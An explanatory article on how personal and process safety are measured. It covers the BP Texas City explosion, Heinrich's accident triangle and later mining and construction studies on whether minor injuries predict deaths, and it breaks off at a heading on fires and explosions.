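# Personal safety versus process safety: the BP Texas City disaster, the accident triangle and the counting of AI incidents

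## What is the difference between personal safety and process safety?

Companies that run oil refineries and chemical plants have to prevent two kinds of accident, and they can be good at preventing one kind but bad at preventing the other. Personal safety, also called occupational safety, means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing releases of hazardous material or energy, such as leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once.

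The best-known case is BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, where explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured another 180 on 23 March 2005, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP then commissioned a group of outside experts, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The panel ranked the accident among the most serious American workplace disasters of the previous two decades. Yet BP's injury rates, the standard measure of safety, had been improving, and the rate at Texas City was very low. The panel found that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Anyone who uses counts of frequent small failures to judge the risk of a rare large one could make a similar mistake, including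 the organisations that now count incidents involving artificial intelligence.

### Two kinds of hazard

A maintenance worker who falls off a ladder in a refinery has had a personal safety accident. The hazard was right next to him and threatened nobody else. Protection against such hazards is fairly simple. Employers train workers to recognise the danger, put guards on machines and provide protective equipment. The Baker Panel noted that the person at risk has at least nominal control over this protection.

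Process safety deals with hazards such as a pipe in the same refinery corroding from the inside until it leaks flammable gas. A worker walking past cannot see the metal thinning, and the gas can reach people who have never touched the pipe, including people who live nearby. Preventing the leak depends on engineers choosing a suitable metal, inspectors measuring the pipe wall on time, and managers shutting the unit down if the wall is too thin.

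It would be a mistake to read the distinction as one between minor and serious accidents. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, treats it as a distinction between types of hazard. A vehicle crash that kills the driver is a personal safety accident, and a gas leak that disperses without igniting is a process safety event although it hurts nobody. Most injuries at work, and most deaths too, come from personal hazards, so figures for injuries and deaths mainly reflect how well a company manages those. (Outside the United States, engineers often say "asset integrity" or "technical integrity" where Americans say "process safety".)

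Process accidents also cause harm that injury figures don't include. A few months after the 2005 explosion, a pipe failure at Texas City caused a reported $30 million in damage, and the authorities ordered people in the surrounding community to stay indoors.

The Baker Panel, following earlier research, believed that most accidents of either kind stem from deficiencies in the systems that a site uses to prevent them. It also believed that an effective system for personal safety does not guarantee an effective one for process safety. For example, badly run ladder checks and badly run pipe inspections are both failures of management, but improving the ladder checks does not make the pipes safer.

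### Barriers

A barrier is a device, procedure or person meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. Plants that handle dangerous materials have many. The Baker Panel distinguished physical controls, such as alarms, from "soft" ones, such as operating procedures, training and operators' experience.

Suppose a pump is filling a tank with petrol. A gauge shows the operator the level in the tank, a separate alarm sounds if the level gets too high, and a written procedure specifies when to stop the pump. Petrol spills only if the gauge gives a misleading reading, the alarm doesn't sound and the operator misses every other sign. Engineers call such a spill a loss of containment, which means an unplanned release of material from the pipes, tanks and vessels meant to hold it.

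The psychologist James Reason pictured barriers as layers with holes in them, and an accident as a path through holes that line up. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, builds on this picture. It warns that barriers deteriorate over time if nobody checks them, and that a serious failing in one critical barrier can sometimes be enough to cause a major accident.

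The deterioration is easy to overlook. If the alarm on the petrol tank breaks, the gauge still works, and the tank may go on filling safely for years. The injury rate does not change in that time, but the tank is one fault closer to a spill.

People sometimes discover a broken barrier before it causes harm. For example, the liquid level rises past the limit and the alarm fails to sound, but a worker who happens to be passing stops the pump. This is a near miss, an event that did no harm but could have in slightly different circumstances. The Health and Safety Executive argued that chance alone often decides whether a failure has a minor or catastrophic outcome, which is a good reason to investigate near misses as carefully as accidents.

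### The recordable injury rate

The measure that most companies know best is the recordable injury rate. It covers work injuries (and work-related illnesses) that need more than first aid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the formula:

**recordable injury rate = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked**

The figure of 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The result is therefore roughly the number of injuries per hundred full-time workers per year. Take a site whose employees work 1,000,000 hours in a year, which is about 500 full-time jobs, and suffer 4 recordable injuries:

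(4 × 200,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.8

Companies use the same formula for narrower groups of injuries. A lost-time injury keeps the worker away from work for at least a day afterwards. If one of the four injuries was a lost-time injury, the site's lost-time rate is 0.2. Other recordable injuries put the worker on lighter duties or into a different job for a while. The total also includes milder cases, which, as the National Safety Council's *Other Recordable Cases* explains, involve no time off or change of duties beyond the day of the injury.

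The recordable rate gives every case the same weight, so a broken back counts as much as a cut that needs stitches. The Chemical Safety Board noted that the official American rate leaves out deaths, while BP's own version counted each death as one injury. At the site in the example, a death would add 0.2 to BP's rate and nothing to the official one.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers also sort their measures by whether the information comes before or after something has gone wrong. A lagging indicator is a measure of failures that have already happened. A leading indicator is a measure of whether people are keeping the barriers in working order, before a failure. This is a separate matter from the difference between personal and process safety, and Hopkins set the two distinctions against each other in a two-by-two table. With examples filled in, it looks like this:

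| | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal safety** | Number of workers who have completed safety training | Recordable injury rate |
| **Process safety** | Share of equipment overdue for inspection | Number of losses of containment |

Leading indicators give people a chance to repair something in time, but they do not predict the future, as IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, cautions. The Baker Panel pointed out that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

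The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is also less clear than it looks in the table. Hopkins compared three measures of the same alarms: the share of alarm tests done on schedule, the share of alarms that fail those tests, and the number of alarms that fail in actual use. Tests done on schedule are normally a leading indicator, and failures in use a lagging one. He found the British guide inconsistent about test failures, which are a leading indicator under its formal definition but a lagging one in one of its examples.

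Near misses are also hard to classify. In a letter to a small employer, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 2016) listed the number of near misses that workers report as a leading indicator. The Chemical Safety Board had classed near misses as lagging. By the definitions above, the Board was right, because in a near miss something has already failed. OSHA's choice makes more sense if the number reflects how willing workers are to speak up, but then we can't tell from the number alone whether a rise in reports is good or bad news.

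The distinction between leading and lagging indicators matters less for explaining Texas City than one might think. The Baker Panel wrote at one point as if BP had gone wrong by relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins objected that the injury rate misled BP because it measured personal safety, and would have misled it whether it was lagging or not. He seems to be right. The panel's own most important recommendation for measurement was to count fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging indicators.

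### Why injury rates became the standard measure

One sensible reason for using injury rates was that injuries happen often enough to count. Hopkins argued that a rate means something only if enough events occur in the period it covers. A large site will usually have some injuries every year, so its managers can see whether the number is going up or down. The same site may go many years without a major explosion, so managers can learn very little from its yearly count of explosions.

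The rate also allows comparison, since every employer uses the same base of 200,000 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates this with an imaginary maker of construction machinery that has 200 employees and a rate of 3.5. Firms of similar size in its industry average 6.5, so its managers know at once that they are doing better than most. (The comparison is shakier for small firms, where, as OSHA warned, a single injury can shift the rate a good deal.)

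The law is another reason companies rely on injury data. American employers must record injuries on a standard OSHA form, so the numbers already exist and are easy to reuse. The Baker Panel found it unsurprising that companies relied too heavily on injury data when OSHA required them to track only injuries. As of 2007, the United States had no universally accepted lagging indicator for process safety. The Chemical Safety Board also criticised OSHA for concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rarer and more destructive accidents.

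Finally, an injury rate is easy to tie to pay, because there is a new figure every year and it is clear which manager was in charge when it rose or fell. Consultants who studied the Texas City refinery shortly before the explosion found that managers watched individual safety closely because, in words the Chemical Safety Board quoted, it "'counted' for or against managers on their current watch". But the consequences of saving money on equipment maintenance might come years later, under a different manager.

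Still, the injury rate does not measure process safety. Suppose the managers of the 500-worker site cut injuries from four a year to two and, in the same year, let half of the alarm tests lapse. The recordable rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the lapsed tests would not affect it. Hopkins observed that nobody in aviation would judge the risk of a plane crash by how often the airline's staff lose time to injuries. The process industries confused the two kinds of safety for longer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that this confusion came to light after accidents in 2000 at Grangemouth, a BP complex in Scotland, and again after Texas City.

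People can easily mistake a falling injury rate for evidence about the risk of explosions, because both are called "safety" and the same managers are responsible for both. If a company has a good figure for injuries and no comparable figure for the state of its barriers, its directors will look at the injury figure when they ask whether the plant is safe.

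## What did Heinrich's accident triangle claim?

For much of the twentieth century, safety managers had a theory that seemed to justify using the number of small accidents to judge the risk of large ones. They usually drew it as a triangle, with one major injury at the top, 29 minor injuries in the middle and 300 accidents without injury at the bottom. Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published these numbers from 1929 onwards. The accident triangle, also called the pyramid, became one of the best-known pictures in workplace safety. People have used it to support several claims, not all of which Heinrich clearly made.

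### Heinrich and his files

Heinrich (1886–1962) spent most of his career at Travelers, one of the largest insurers in the United States, where he was assistant superintendent of the engineering and inspection division. Travelers insured employers against the cost of injuries to their workers, so it had many accident claims on file and a financial interest in preventing accidents. The company issued a pamphlet by Heinrich (1929), *The foundation of a major injury*, and two years later he published the book that made him famous, *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He revised it in 1941, 1950 and 1959. In *Book review*, the safety historian Carsten Busch traces the core of the book to a handful of articles from 1926 to 1929 and describes the book as mainly for managers.

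The triangle depends on a distinction between the cause of an accident, the accident itself and the injury. Heinrich explained it to insurance statisticians in 1929, in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*. For example, a worker ignores a safety rule (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury). The same collision might have left him with only a bruise, or no injury at all.

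In the same paper Heinrich complained that insurance statistics did not record the real causes of accidents. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and the gears injured him, the insurer's code listed the accident under lathes and gears and left out the disregard of instructions, which Heinrich considered the cause.

He nevertheless used insurance files to work out the causes of accidents in general. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compares the four editions of the book and quotes them at length. Heinrich took 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners, and concluded that unsafe acts by people caused 88 percent of accidents. The triangle came from a separate and much more obscure study. In the first three editions he called it only "most interesting and absorbing", and in 1959 he added that it had covered more than 5,000 cases. (Later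 accounts have confused matters further. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* has Heinrich working with around 1,500 organisations.)

### What counted as a major injury

Heinrich defined a "major injury" as any case that the employer reported to an insurer or to the state's compensation commissioner. This is much milder than a death or a permanent disability, which is how many readers understand the term and how Gesinger's *Introduction* explains it. A minor injury was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. A no-injury accident was an unplanned event, such as a slip or a flying object, that could have hurt someone or damaged property. These definitions hardly changed between editions.

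Heinrich wrote that the great majority of major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments, and that some did not cost the worker any time off. His wording was inconsistent, since he called the top layer "a major or lost-time case" when he stated the ratio. But Manuele concludes that Heinrich counted any injury needing more than first aid as major, so almost every injury that American employers must now record would belong in the top layer.

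Companies such as BP that watched their recordable injury rates were therefore counting the tip of Heinrich's triangle, not its base. Even if his numbers were exactly right, they would only relate near misses and first-aid cases to recordable injuries. A manager could not use them to estimate how many deaths to expect, and no layer of the triangle represents explosions.

Manuele heard a safety director announce that one death and 30 injuries that kept people away from work, all in one year, had confirmed Heinrich's ratio at his company. By Heinrich's definitions, all 31 cases belonged in the top layer of the triangle.

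### Three claims in one picture

Someone who appeals to the triangle may have any of these claims in mind:

- Small accidents outnumber large ones.
- The ratio between them is fixed, at 1:29:300 or at some other set of numbers.
- Small and large accidents have the same causes, so reducing the small ones reduces the large ones in proportion.

The idea of shared causes is known as the common-cause hypothesis. (Engineers also speak of a common-cause failure, which is a different idea: one fault that disables several barriers at once.)

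Hardly anyone disputes that small accidents usually outnumber large ones, but there are exceptions. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blog review by a safety practitioner, gives the example of trains and track workers. A train either kills the worker or misses him, and very few people need first aid after being hit. A diagram of these accidents looks more like an uneven hourglass than a triangle.

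Safety campaigns often use the fixed ratio. The U.S. Air Force's graphic *Too many incidents* presents it as a forecast that every 300 near misses will bring 29 minor injuries. Heinrich was more careful in places. The blog review points out that in the 1941 edition he wrote that the number of no-injury accidents would probably never be known exactly, and that on another page he gave a quite different ratio of 1:82:2553.

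Heinrich wrote that the main causes of no-injury accidents were, "in average cases, identical with the predominant causes of major injuries". His figure of 88 percent for accidents caused by unsafe acts made this easier to accept. If it was right, small and large accidents seemed to have a single cause, which a supervisor could remove by correcting the workers.

But that figure depended partly on how he counted. Heinrich attributed each accident either to a person or to a machine, never to both. A study of 91,773 cases in Pennsylvania in 1953 allowed for both, and found unsafe acts in 93 percent of non-fatal injuries and hazardous conditions in 92 percent. "Unsafe act" is also a broad label that covers both lifting a box badly and opening the wrong valve.

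It is less clear that Heinrich promised a proportional reduction, so that a company which halved its minor injuries would also halve its major ones. Manuele quotes no passage in which Heinrich says this. Heinrich made the weaker claim that minor injuries held "the most valuable clues to accident causes", which is a reason to investigate them.

An invented example shows how small accidents can outnumber large ones although reducing them does nothing about the large ones. Suppose a warehouse has two kinds of accident. Workers cut their hands when they open boxes, which never does serious harm, and forklift trucks hit people, which sometimes does. Its managers could buy safer knives, which would prevent 300 of the cuts, or build separate walkways, which would halve the forklift accidents. Over ten years the figures would be:

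| | Minor injuries | Serious injuries | Minor injuries per serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 (380 cuts, 20 forklift) | 4 (all forklift) | 100 |
| Safer knives | 100 (80 cuts, 20 forklift) | 4 (all forklift) | 25 |
| Separate walkways | 390 (380 cuts, 10 forklift) | 2 (all forklift) | 195 |

Small accidents outnumber large ones in every row, but the knives cut minor injuries by 75 percent without preventing any serious ones, while the walkways halve serious injuries and cut minor ones by only 2.5 percent. A manager whose bonus depends on the total number of injuries would therefore buy the knives.

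The common-cause hypothesis works well for forklift accidents alone, though. They cause five minor injuries for each serious one with or without the walkways, so adding the walkways reduces both in the same proportion.

### Bird's ratio and the spread of the triangle

In the late 1960s Frank Bird produced a new triangle using about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) gives Bird's ratio as one major injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 with no injury, or 1:10:30:600. Other researchers found different ratios. In 1972 Fletcher studied 50 plants belonging to one multinational company and found 19 minor injuries and 175 accidents with damage or no harm for each major injury.

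The ratio also varies widely between industries. British figures that Rebbitt reproduces show 48 non-injury accidents for each reportable injury in food manufacturing and 3,569 in construction. Some of the differences between studies may come from different definitions or from how carefully people reported. Still, it is hard to see how one ratio could fit both a food factory and a building site, and a company whose numbers don't match Heinrich's or Bird's has no reason to think its records are wrong.

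Bird's more important contribution was to state the proportional claim explicitly. According to Rebbitt, Bird and his co-author George Germain argued that companies could shrink every level of the pyramid in proportion, including serious incidents, by reporting, investigating and preventing near misses and minor incidents.

If serious injuries always come in a fixed proportion to minor ones, a company that eliminates its minor injuries will also have no serious ones. This reasoning leads easily to a target of zero injuries. *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* (2016), an article on a safety practitioner's blog, identifies the idea as a foundation of "Zero Harm" programmes and of behaviour-based safety, both of which consultants promoted vigorously. In behaviour-based safety, observers watch people at work, praise what they do safely and correct what they do unsafely.

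Heinrich's figures and terms changed as these programmes adopted them. Rebbitt notes that people rounded his 88 percent up to 90, and that "unsafe acts" became "unsafe behaviors". He reproduces a pyramid from a 2003 ConocoPhillips study with one death at the top, then 30 lost-workday cases, 300 recordable injuries, an estimated 3,000 near misses and, at the bottom, an estimated 300,000 "at-risk behaviors". Recordable injuries, which would have been the tip of Heinrich's triangle, were now in the middle. A manager could reasonably conclude from this pyramid that preventing a death meant correcting thousands of small lapses by workers.

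Krause, a leading advocate of behaviour-based safety, wrote in 1990 that 80 to 90 percent of incidents resulted from behaviour. But in 2005, in a passage that Manuele quotes, he wrote that dividing causes into behaviour and equipment was not useful and could be harmful.

The triangle could also make it harder to discuss evidence that didn't fit. Taubitz was global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues noticed that the hazards killing people were unrelated to the sprains and strains in the company's injury reports. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he said that belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier" when they took this to senior management.

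### Manuele's critique

Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, could not find the research behind the ratios. He asked Dan Petersen, who had prepared the fifth edition of the book with Nestor Roos after Heinrich's death. Petersen said they had had to rely entirely on the earlier editions. Nobody can now check how Heinrich chose or sorted his cases.

Manuele also found that the description of the 330 accidents changed from one edition to the next:

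| Edition | How Heinrich described the 330 accidents |
|---|---|
| 1931 | They "all have the same cause" |
| 1941 | They are "similar" and "of the same kind"; the sentence about the same cause is gone |
| 1950 | They are "of the same kind and involving the same person" |
| 1959 | As in 1950, but Heinrich now describes the source as a study of over 5,000 cases |

Heinrich kept the same numbers throughout, but he did not explain the changes or mention any new data. Manuele also thought the 5,000 cases were implausible, and he doubted that the database had ever existed. If the cases followed the ratio, more than 4,500 were accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

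That may go too far. Heinrich called the ratio an estimate, and he could have started from 5,000 injuries and estimated how many similar accidents had done no harm. But then the 300 at the base of the triangle would be a guess that nobody can check. Manuele's own reading gives the ratio little more support, because only about 15 of the 5,000 cases would have been major injuries.

The later wording also produces strange results. Manuele imagines a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. If the ratio applied to such accidents, he would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt. Heinrich also wrote that an unsafe act happens several hundred times *before* a serious injury. A ratio of 1 in 330 doesn't imply that, since the serious injury could equally come first.

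Manuele's main objection, which does not depend on the lost files, is that reducing the number of accidents need not reduce their severity. In his experience, many serious injuries were unusual events with several interacting causes, and the records rarely contained anything similar. He also cited insurance figures in which small claims had fallen faster than large ones. He feared that companies that expected severity to fall with frequency would concentrate on frequent, less important injuries and miss chances to prevent the worst ones.

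The missing data are a good reason to stop quoting 1:29:300 as a finding, but they do not show that small and large accidents have different causes. Rebbitt describes a reply in which the safety writer Paul Difford made a similar point, arguing that nobody had produced evidence that Heinrich was wrong. This is a weak defence of the numbers, since Heinrich was responsible for supporting them, but a fair comment on what Manuele's search through the editions could prove.

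### Did his critics misread him?

Heinrich's defenders say that people attack him for things he did not write. Busch, in *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, a book about Heinrich's life and work, says that few people who argue about him have read him, partly because his work has been out of print for decades. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, had earlier examined how "new view" writers discuss him. These writers want investigators to ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Busch found that they rarely asked this about Heinrich, and that they attributed claims to him that his writings did not support.

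The defence of the triangle itself relies on the word "similar". *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* argues from the 1941 edition that Heinrich was comparing accidents of the same kind that had different consequences. Nobody who kept this in mind, the paper argues, would expect fewer slips and trips to prevent a refinery explosion, and it cites Texas City as an example. It also faults Manuele for ignoring the fifth edition, in which Petersen and Roos had already written that the ratios did not apply everywhere and that electrical work had a different triangle from materials handling.

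The text gives this defence some support. Although "similar" was missing in 1931, the sentence that Heinrich dropped, about 330 accidents with the same cause, could mean that about one in 330 such accidents will end in a major injury. That is close to what the defenders say he meant. Manuele took the sentence to mean that accidents in general have one cause, which is absurd.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with this defence. Heinrich wrote about the causes of accidents "in average cases" without limiting himself to one kind of accident. And if each kind has its own triangle, there was little point in publishing a single ratio for the whole of industry. Defenders can therefore keep the common-cause hypothesis, for accidents of the same kind, only if they give up the fixed ratio. Difford gives up more than this, rejecting any universal ratio, doubting that all accidents share common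 causes, and denying that fewer minor injuries will bring a proportional fall in major ones.

The two sides disagree more about Heinrich than about how to prevent accidents. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may warn of severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as powered vehicles or live electrical equipment. This is close to the defenders' rule of comparing accidents of the same kind. On either view, refinery managers who wanted warning of an explosion should have looked at leaks and small fires rather than cut fingers.

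It can still be hard to decide which accidents are alike. Two leaks of the same gas may look identical in the records, although one came from a corroded pipe and the other from a valve left open. Inspecting pipes more often would help prevent the first but not the second.

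## Do minor injuries predict deaths and major accidents?

Nobody can recover Heinrich's files, but later researchers have tested the triangle on other records. Their results seem to conflict. American mining sites with more small incidents were more likely to have a death the following year, but injury rates and deaths had no visible connection in a group of construction companies. Other researchers have compared the causes of minor and serious injuries, and one team checked whether chemical plants with few injuries also had few serious chemical accidents.

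Much of the conflict arises because people treat all of these as tests of one claim. Whether sprains predict deaths is a separate question from whether they predict explosions, and BP needed to answer the second.

### Deaths at the same mine

The strongest evidence for the triangle comes from *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018). Yorio and Moore worked for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government research agency, and had records of 27,446 mines for the years 2000 to 2012. Each mine keeps the same identification number from year to year, so they could compare a mine's incidents in one year with whether anybody died there in the next. This comparison is much closer to what a safety manager needs than an industry-wide ratio.

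Deaths were rare even in mining. Only 574 of the mines, about 2 percent, had any year with a death. The researchers expressed their results as odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident went with 10 percent higher odds of a death in the following year. (When deaths are this rare, 10 percent higher odds are practically the same as a 10 percent higher probability.)

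| Type of incident | Number in the data | Odds ratio for a death next year | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other injury needing more than first aid | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

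Each of the four kinds of incident predicted deaths on its own. But a mine with a thousand workers will usually have more sprains and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if both are equally safe. Once the researchers adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of incident, the two middle categories no longer predicted deaths. Those categories contain about 99 percent of the non-fatal injuries in the data and are nearly the same as the injuries included in a recordable rate.

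A simpler comparison in the same paper supports the triangle more. Mines about to have a fatal year averaged 3.62 injuries with lost or restricted days per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 1.70 for other mines and years. Because these are rates, mine size cannot explain the whole difference.

The type of mine might still explain the link between injuries and deaths, because neither analysis adjusts for it. Almost half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, and a fifth were coal mines. If coal mining causes more injuries and more deaths than digging gravel, injuries would appear to predict deaths across the industry, even if preventing sprains at a coal mine did not make deaths there less likely.

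Mines that were about to have a fatal year had nearly seven times as many reportable events without injury per hour worked as other mines, a much bigger difference than for injuries. This is limited support for the base of Heinrich's triangle, because Heinrich included any slip or flying object that might have hurt someone, whereas American mines have to report only certain dangerous events, including explosions of gas or dust, floods, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than half an hour after discovery. About 75 percent of the events in the data were falls of rock from the roof or the working face.

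A rockfall that misses everybody is a near miss from a hazard that kills miners. The mining data are therefore a good argument for investigating near misses of that kind, but they tell us little about slips and trips. (The type of mine matters here too, since a gravel pit has no roof to fall in.)

Yorio and Moore also calculated that about 83 near misses would raise the risk of a death as much as one permanently disabling injury. This seems to be a mistake, because odds ratios multiply. Just 25 near misses, each with an odds ratio of 1.08, raise the odds of a death by a factor of 1.08²⁵, or about 6.8, which is slightly more than one disabling injury does. With the adjusted figures in the last column of the table, the number of near misses needed falls to about 16. A company could not base forecasts on a ratio that changes this much with the method of analysis, and Yorio and Moore themselves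 concluded that mining has no fixed ratio.

The researchers found a clearer pattern when they sorted the mines by the number of days lost to injuries. After allowing for hours worked, they found that mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost between 17 and 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and those that lost fewer than 17 showed no significant difference. So the severity of a mine's injuries may predict deaths better than their number does. But the researchers chose these cut-off points after trying several others, which tends to make a pattern look clearer than it is.

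The paper ends by recommending that mines try to reduce small incidents, and predicts that deaths will then fall by an unknown proportion. The data do not show this, because the researchers compared mines as they were and did not observe what happened when a mine set out to have fewer small incidents. They also did not test whether the small incidents and the deaths had common causes. They treated every year with a death alike, whether one miner died or many, so their results concern deaths at work in general and not disasters.

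### Deaths at construction companies

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), however, found no association between changes in the recordable injury rate and deaths. Their paper, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, used monthly numbers of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. (TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is another name for the recordable injury rate.) The researchers concluded that recordable injuries and deaths follow different patterns and happen for different reasons.

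They also concluded that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the recordable rate was random. They based this figure on models that predicted each company's later injury rates from its past ones. The best model was right in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. Past rates predicted later ones reasonably well only when a company had at least 100 months of data, which is more than eight years, and few managers wait that long to judge a contractor or pay a bonus.

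However, the randomness also makes the lack of a correlation with deaths harder to interpret. If the recordable rate moves mostly by chance, it would hardly correlate with deaths even if both had the same causes. A bathroom scale that shows a random number every morning won't predict heart disease, but that doesn't make weight irrelevant to it. Hallowell and colleagues therefore have a good case that directors should not treat this year's recordable rate as a sign of how likely a death is. Their case that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons is weaker, because they did not examine the causes of either.

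Their account of the data also has problems. They describe a data set of 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would require more than 100 million full-time workers at ten companies over the 15 years that they say the records covered (elsewhere they say 17). A figure in billions would be plausible, so "trillion" may be a typo. More importantly, they do not give the number of deaths or the size of the association they tested, and refer readers to a dissertation by Salas, one of the team, for details. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether they found good evidence of no relationship or had too few deaths to detect one.

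### Do minor and serious injuries have the same causes?

Researchers can also compare the causes of minor and serious accidents directly, by reading descriptions of individual accidents. Earlier studies that did this disagreed. Yorio and Moore cite Saloniemi and Oksanen, who found that accidents of different severity had different causes, and Wright and van der Schaaf, who found consistent causes on British railways.

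The best-known recent work began because large companies were worried that their rates of serious injuries and fatalities (SIFs) were not falling, even though their recordable injury rates were. Krause, the consultant described in the previous section as an advocate of behaviour-based safety, reported in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2010) on a project sponsored by seven companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BHP Billiton. Martin and Black give a fuller account in *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). Both papers describe seven multinational sponsors, six of which supplied the main data, and report almost the same results. They appear to describe the same project, so it would be wrong to count them as independent confirmation of each other.

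According to ASSP, the American rate of non-fatal recordable injuries fell by 51 percent in 15 years, while the rate of deaths fell by 25.5 percent. If serious and minor accidents always fell in proportion, the two figures would have been about the same. Reporting could explain part of the gap, because a company can leave a sprain out of its records much more easily than a death.

The researchers looked for an explanation in what they called SIF potential. An event has SIF potential if it could credibly have caused a serious injury or a death, whatever the actual outcome. For example, one worker breaks a foot by stepping on a rock in the car park, and another breaks a foot when a forklift drives over it. Both cases look the same in the official injury log, but the second worker could easily have died.

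After reading 571 case descriptions, the team estimated that an average of 21 percent of reported cases had the potential to cause a serious injury or fatality (SIF), with a range of 10 to 36 percent between companies. Krause similarly reports that about 80 percent of the less serious injuries had little potential to be worse.

The average share for all recordable injuries may be lower than 21 percent, because the researchers excluded injuries with ergonomic causes, such as strains from lifting, which are common and rarely life-threatening.

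They then compared the causes of two groups of cases. The main results were:

| Main cause | Serious injuries, deaths and other cases with SIF potential (55 cases) | Cases without SIF potential (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a life-saving rule or programme | 42% | 0% |
| Unnoticed change in the danger of a routine task | 29% | 17% |
| Other human factors | 11% | 74% |

Martin and Black took this as evidence that serious injuries have different causes from minor ones. But their first group also included minor injuries and near misses that could have caused serious injury or death, so they compared dangerous situations with less dangerous ones, not serious outcomes with minor ones. Their figures are consistent with a fatal fall from a scaffold having the same causes as a fall that only bruises the worker.

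Part of the difference may also come from how SIF potential is defined. Companies write life-saving rules for work that can kill people, such as work at height or under suspended loads, so if someone breaks one of these rules and gets hurt, analysts will nearly always decide that the event had SIF potential. This would help explain why none of the cases without SIF potential involved the failure of a life-saving rule.

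A statistical analysis of 457 cases gave similar results. Its model used features such as the type of work to sort cases into those with and without SIF potential, and it was right 78 percent of the time. That is a modest improvement on the 70 percent it would have scored by putting every case in the group with SIF potential, since 319 of the cases belonged there. Some individual features were much more informative. Of 126 injuries involving mobile equipment, watercraft, suspended loads or work at height, 114 had SIF potential.

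The practical side of this research is more convincing than its claims about causes. ASSP describes a worker replacing a valve on a scaffold 30 feet above the ground. His safety line is tied to a cable tray, and the scaffold's top rail is loose. He trips and falls through the rail, and the tray collapses. Workers at the site routinely tied their lines to whatever was at hand, and nobody had inspected the scaffold. A supervisor could have found this out on any ordinary day, before anyone was hurt. The researchers judged that interviews or observations could have revealed the underlying problems in 87 percent of the 55 cases in the table's first group, although hindsight makes it easier to see which problems mattered.

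Linda Bellamy went further in 2015, using Dutch records of workplace accidents to build a separate triangle for each type of hazard. She concluded that studying ordinary workplace accidents can help prevent major ones if both involve the same type of hazard. Heinrich's defenders likewise would compare only accidents of the same kind. The Dutch records are less useful for testing the bottom of the triangle, because they contain only accidents serious enough that employers had to report them.

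### Protection from hazards that can kill

*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, by Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (June 2026), tests whether companies that control dangerous hazards well have fewer serious injuries. It covers 31 utility and construction companies in North America. Trained observers watched crews at work and listed every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of a 150-kilogram load dropped from one metre. They noted whether each hazard had a direct control, meaning a safeguard that targets that source of energy and still works if somebody makes a mistake, such as a solid barrier or a harness that stops a fall. A crew that faces four such hazards and has direct controls for three scores 75 percent.

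The observers also rated the meetings that crews hold before a job to discuss its dangers. Bayona and colleagues found that companies with lower past injury rates held better meetings and controlled high-energy hazards better. Companies that controlled these hazards better, in turn, had lower rates of serious injuries and deaths.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier construction study, whose lead author was Hallowell. Lower injury rates can go with better controls, and better controls with fewer deaths, without lower injury rates going with fewer deaths. For example, tall people tend to have larger feet, and people with larger feet tend to buy wider shoes, but tall people need not buy wider shoes on average if some short people have very wide feet. The injury rate may be related to the part of a company's safety work that affects everyday accidents, while deaths may depend on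 another part.

The study was also small for its purpose. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 26 companies, but they excluded five because the observers did not agree well enough and three because their data were outliers, which left only 23 if these were eight different companies. The injury records covered 18 months before the observations but only four months after them, a short time to learn whether good controls prevent rare injuries. Still, checking whether workers have protection from a lethal hazard seems a more sensible way to estimate the risk of death than counting sprains.

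### Fires, explosions and chemical releases

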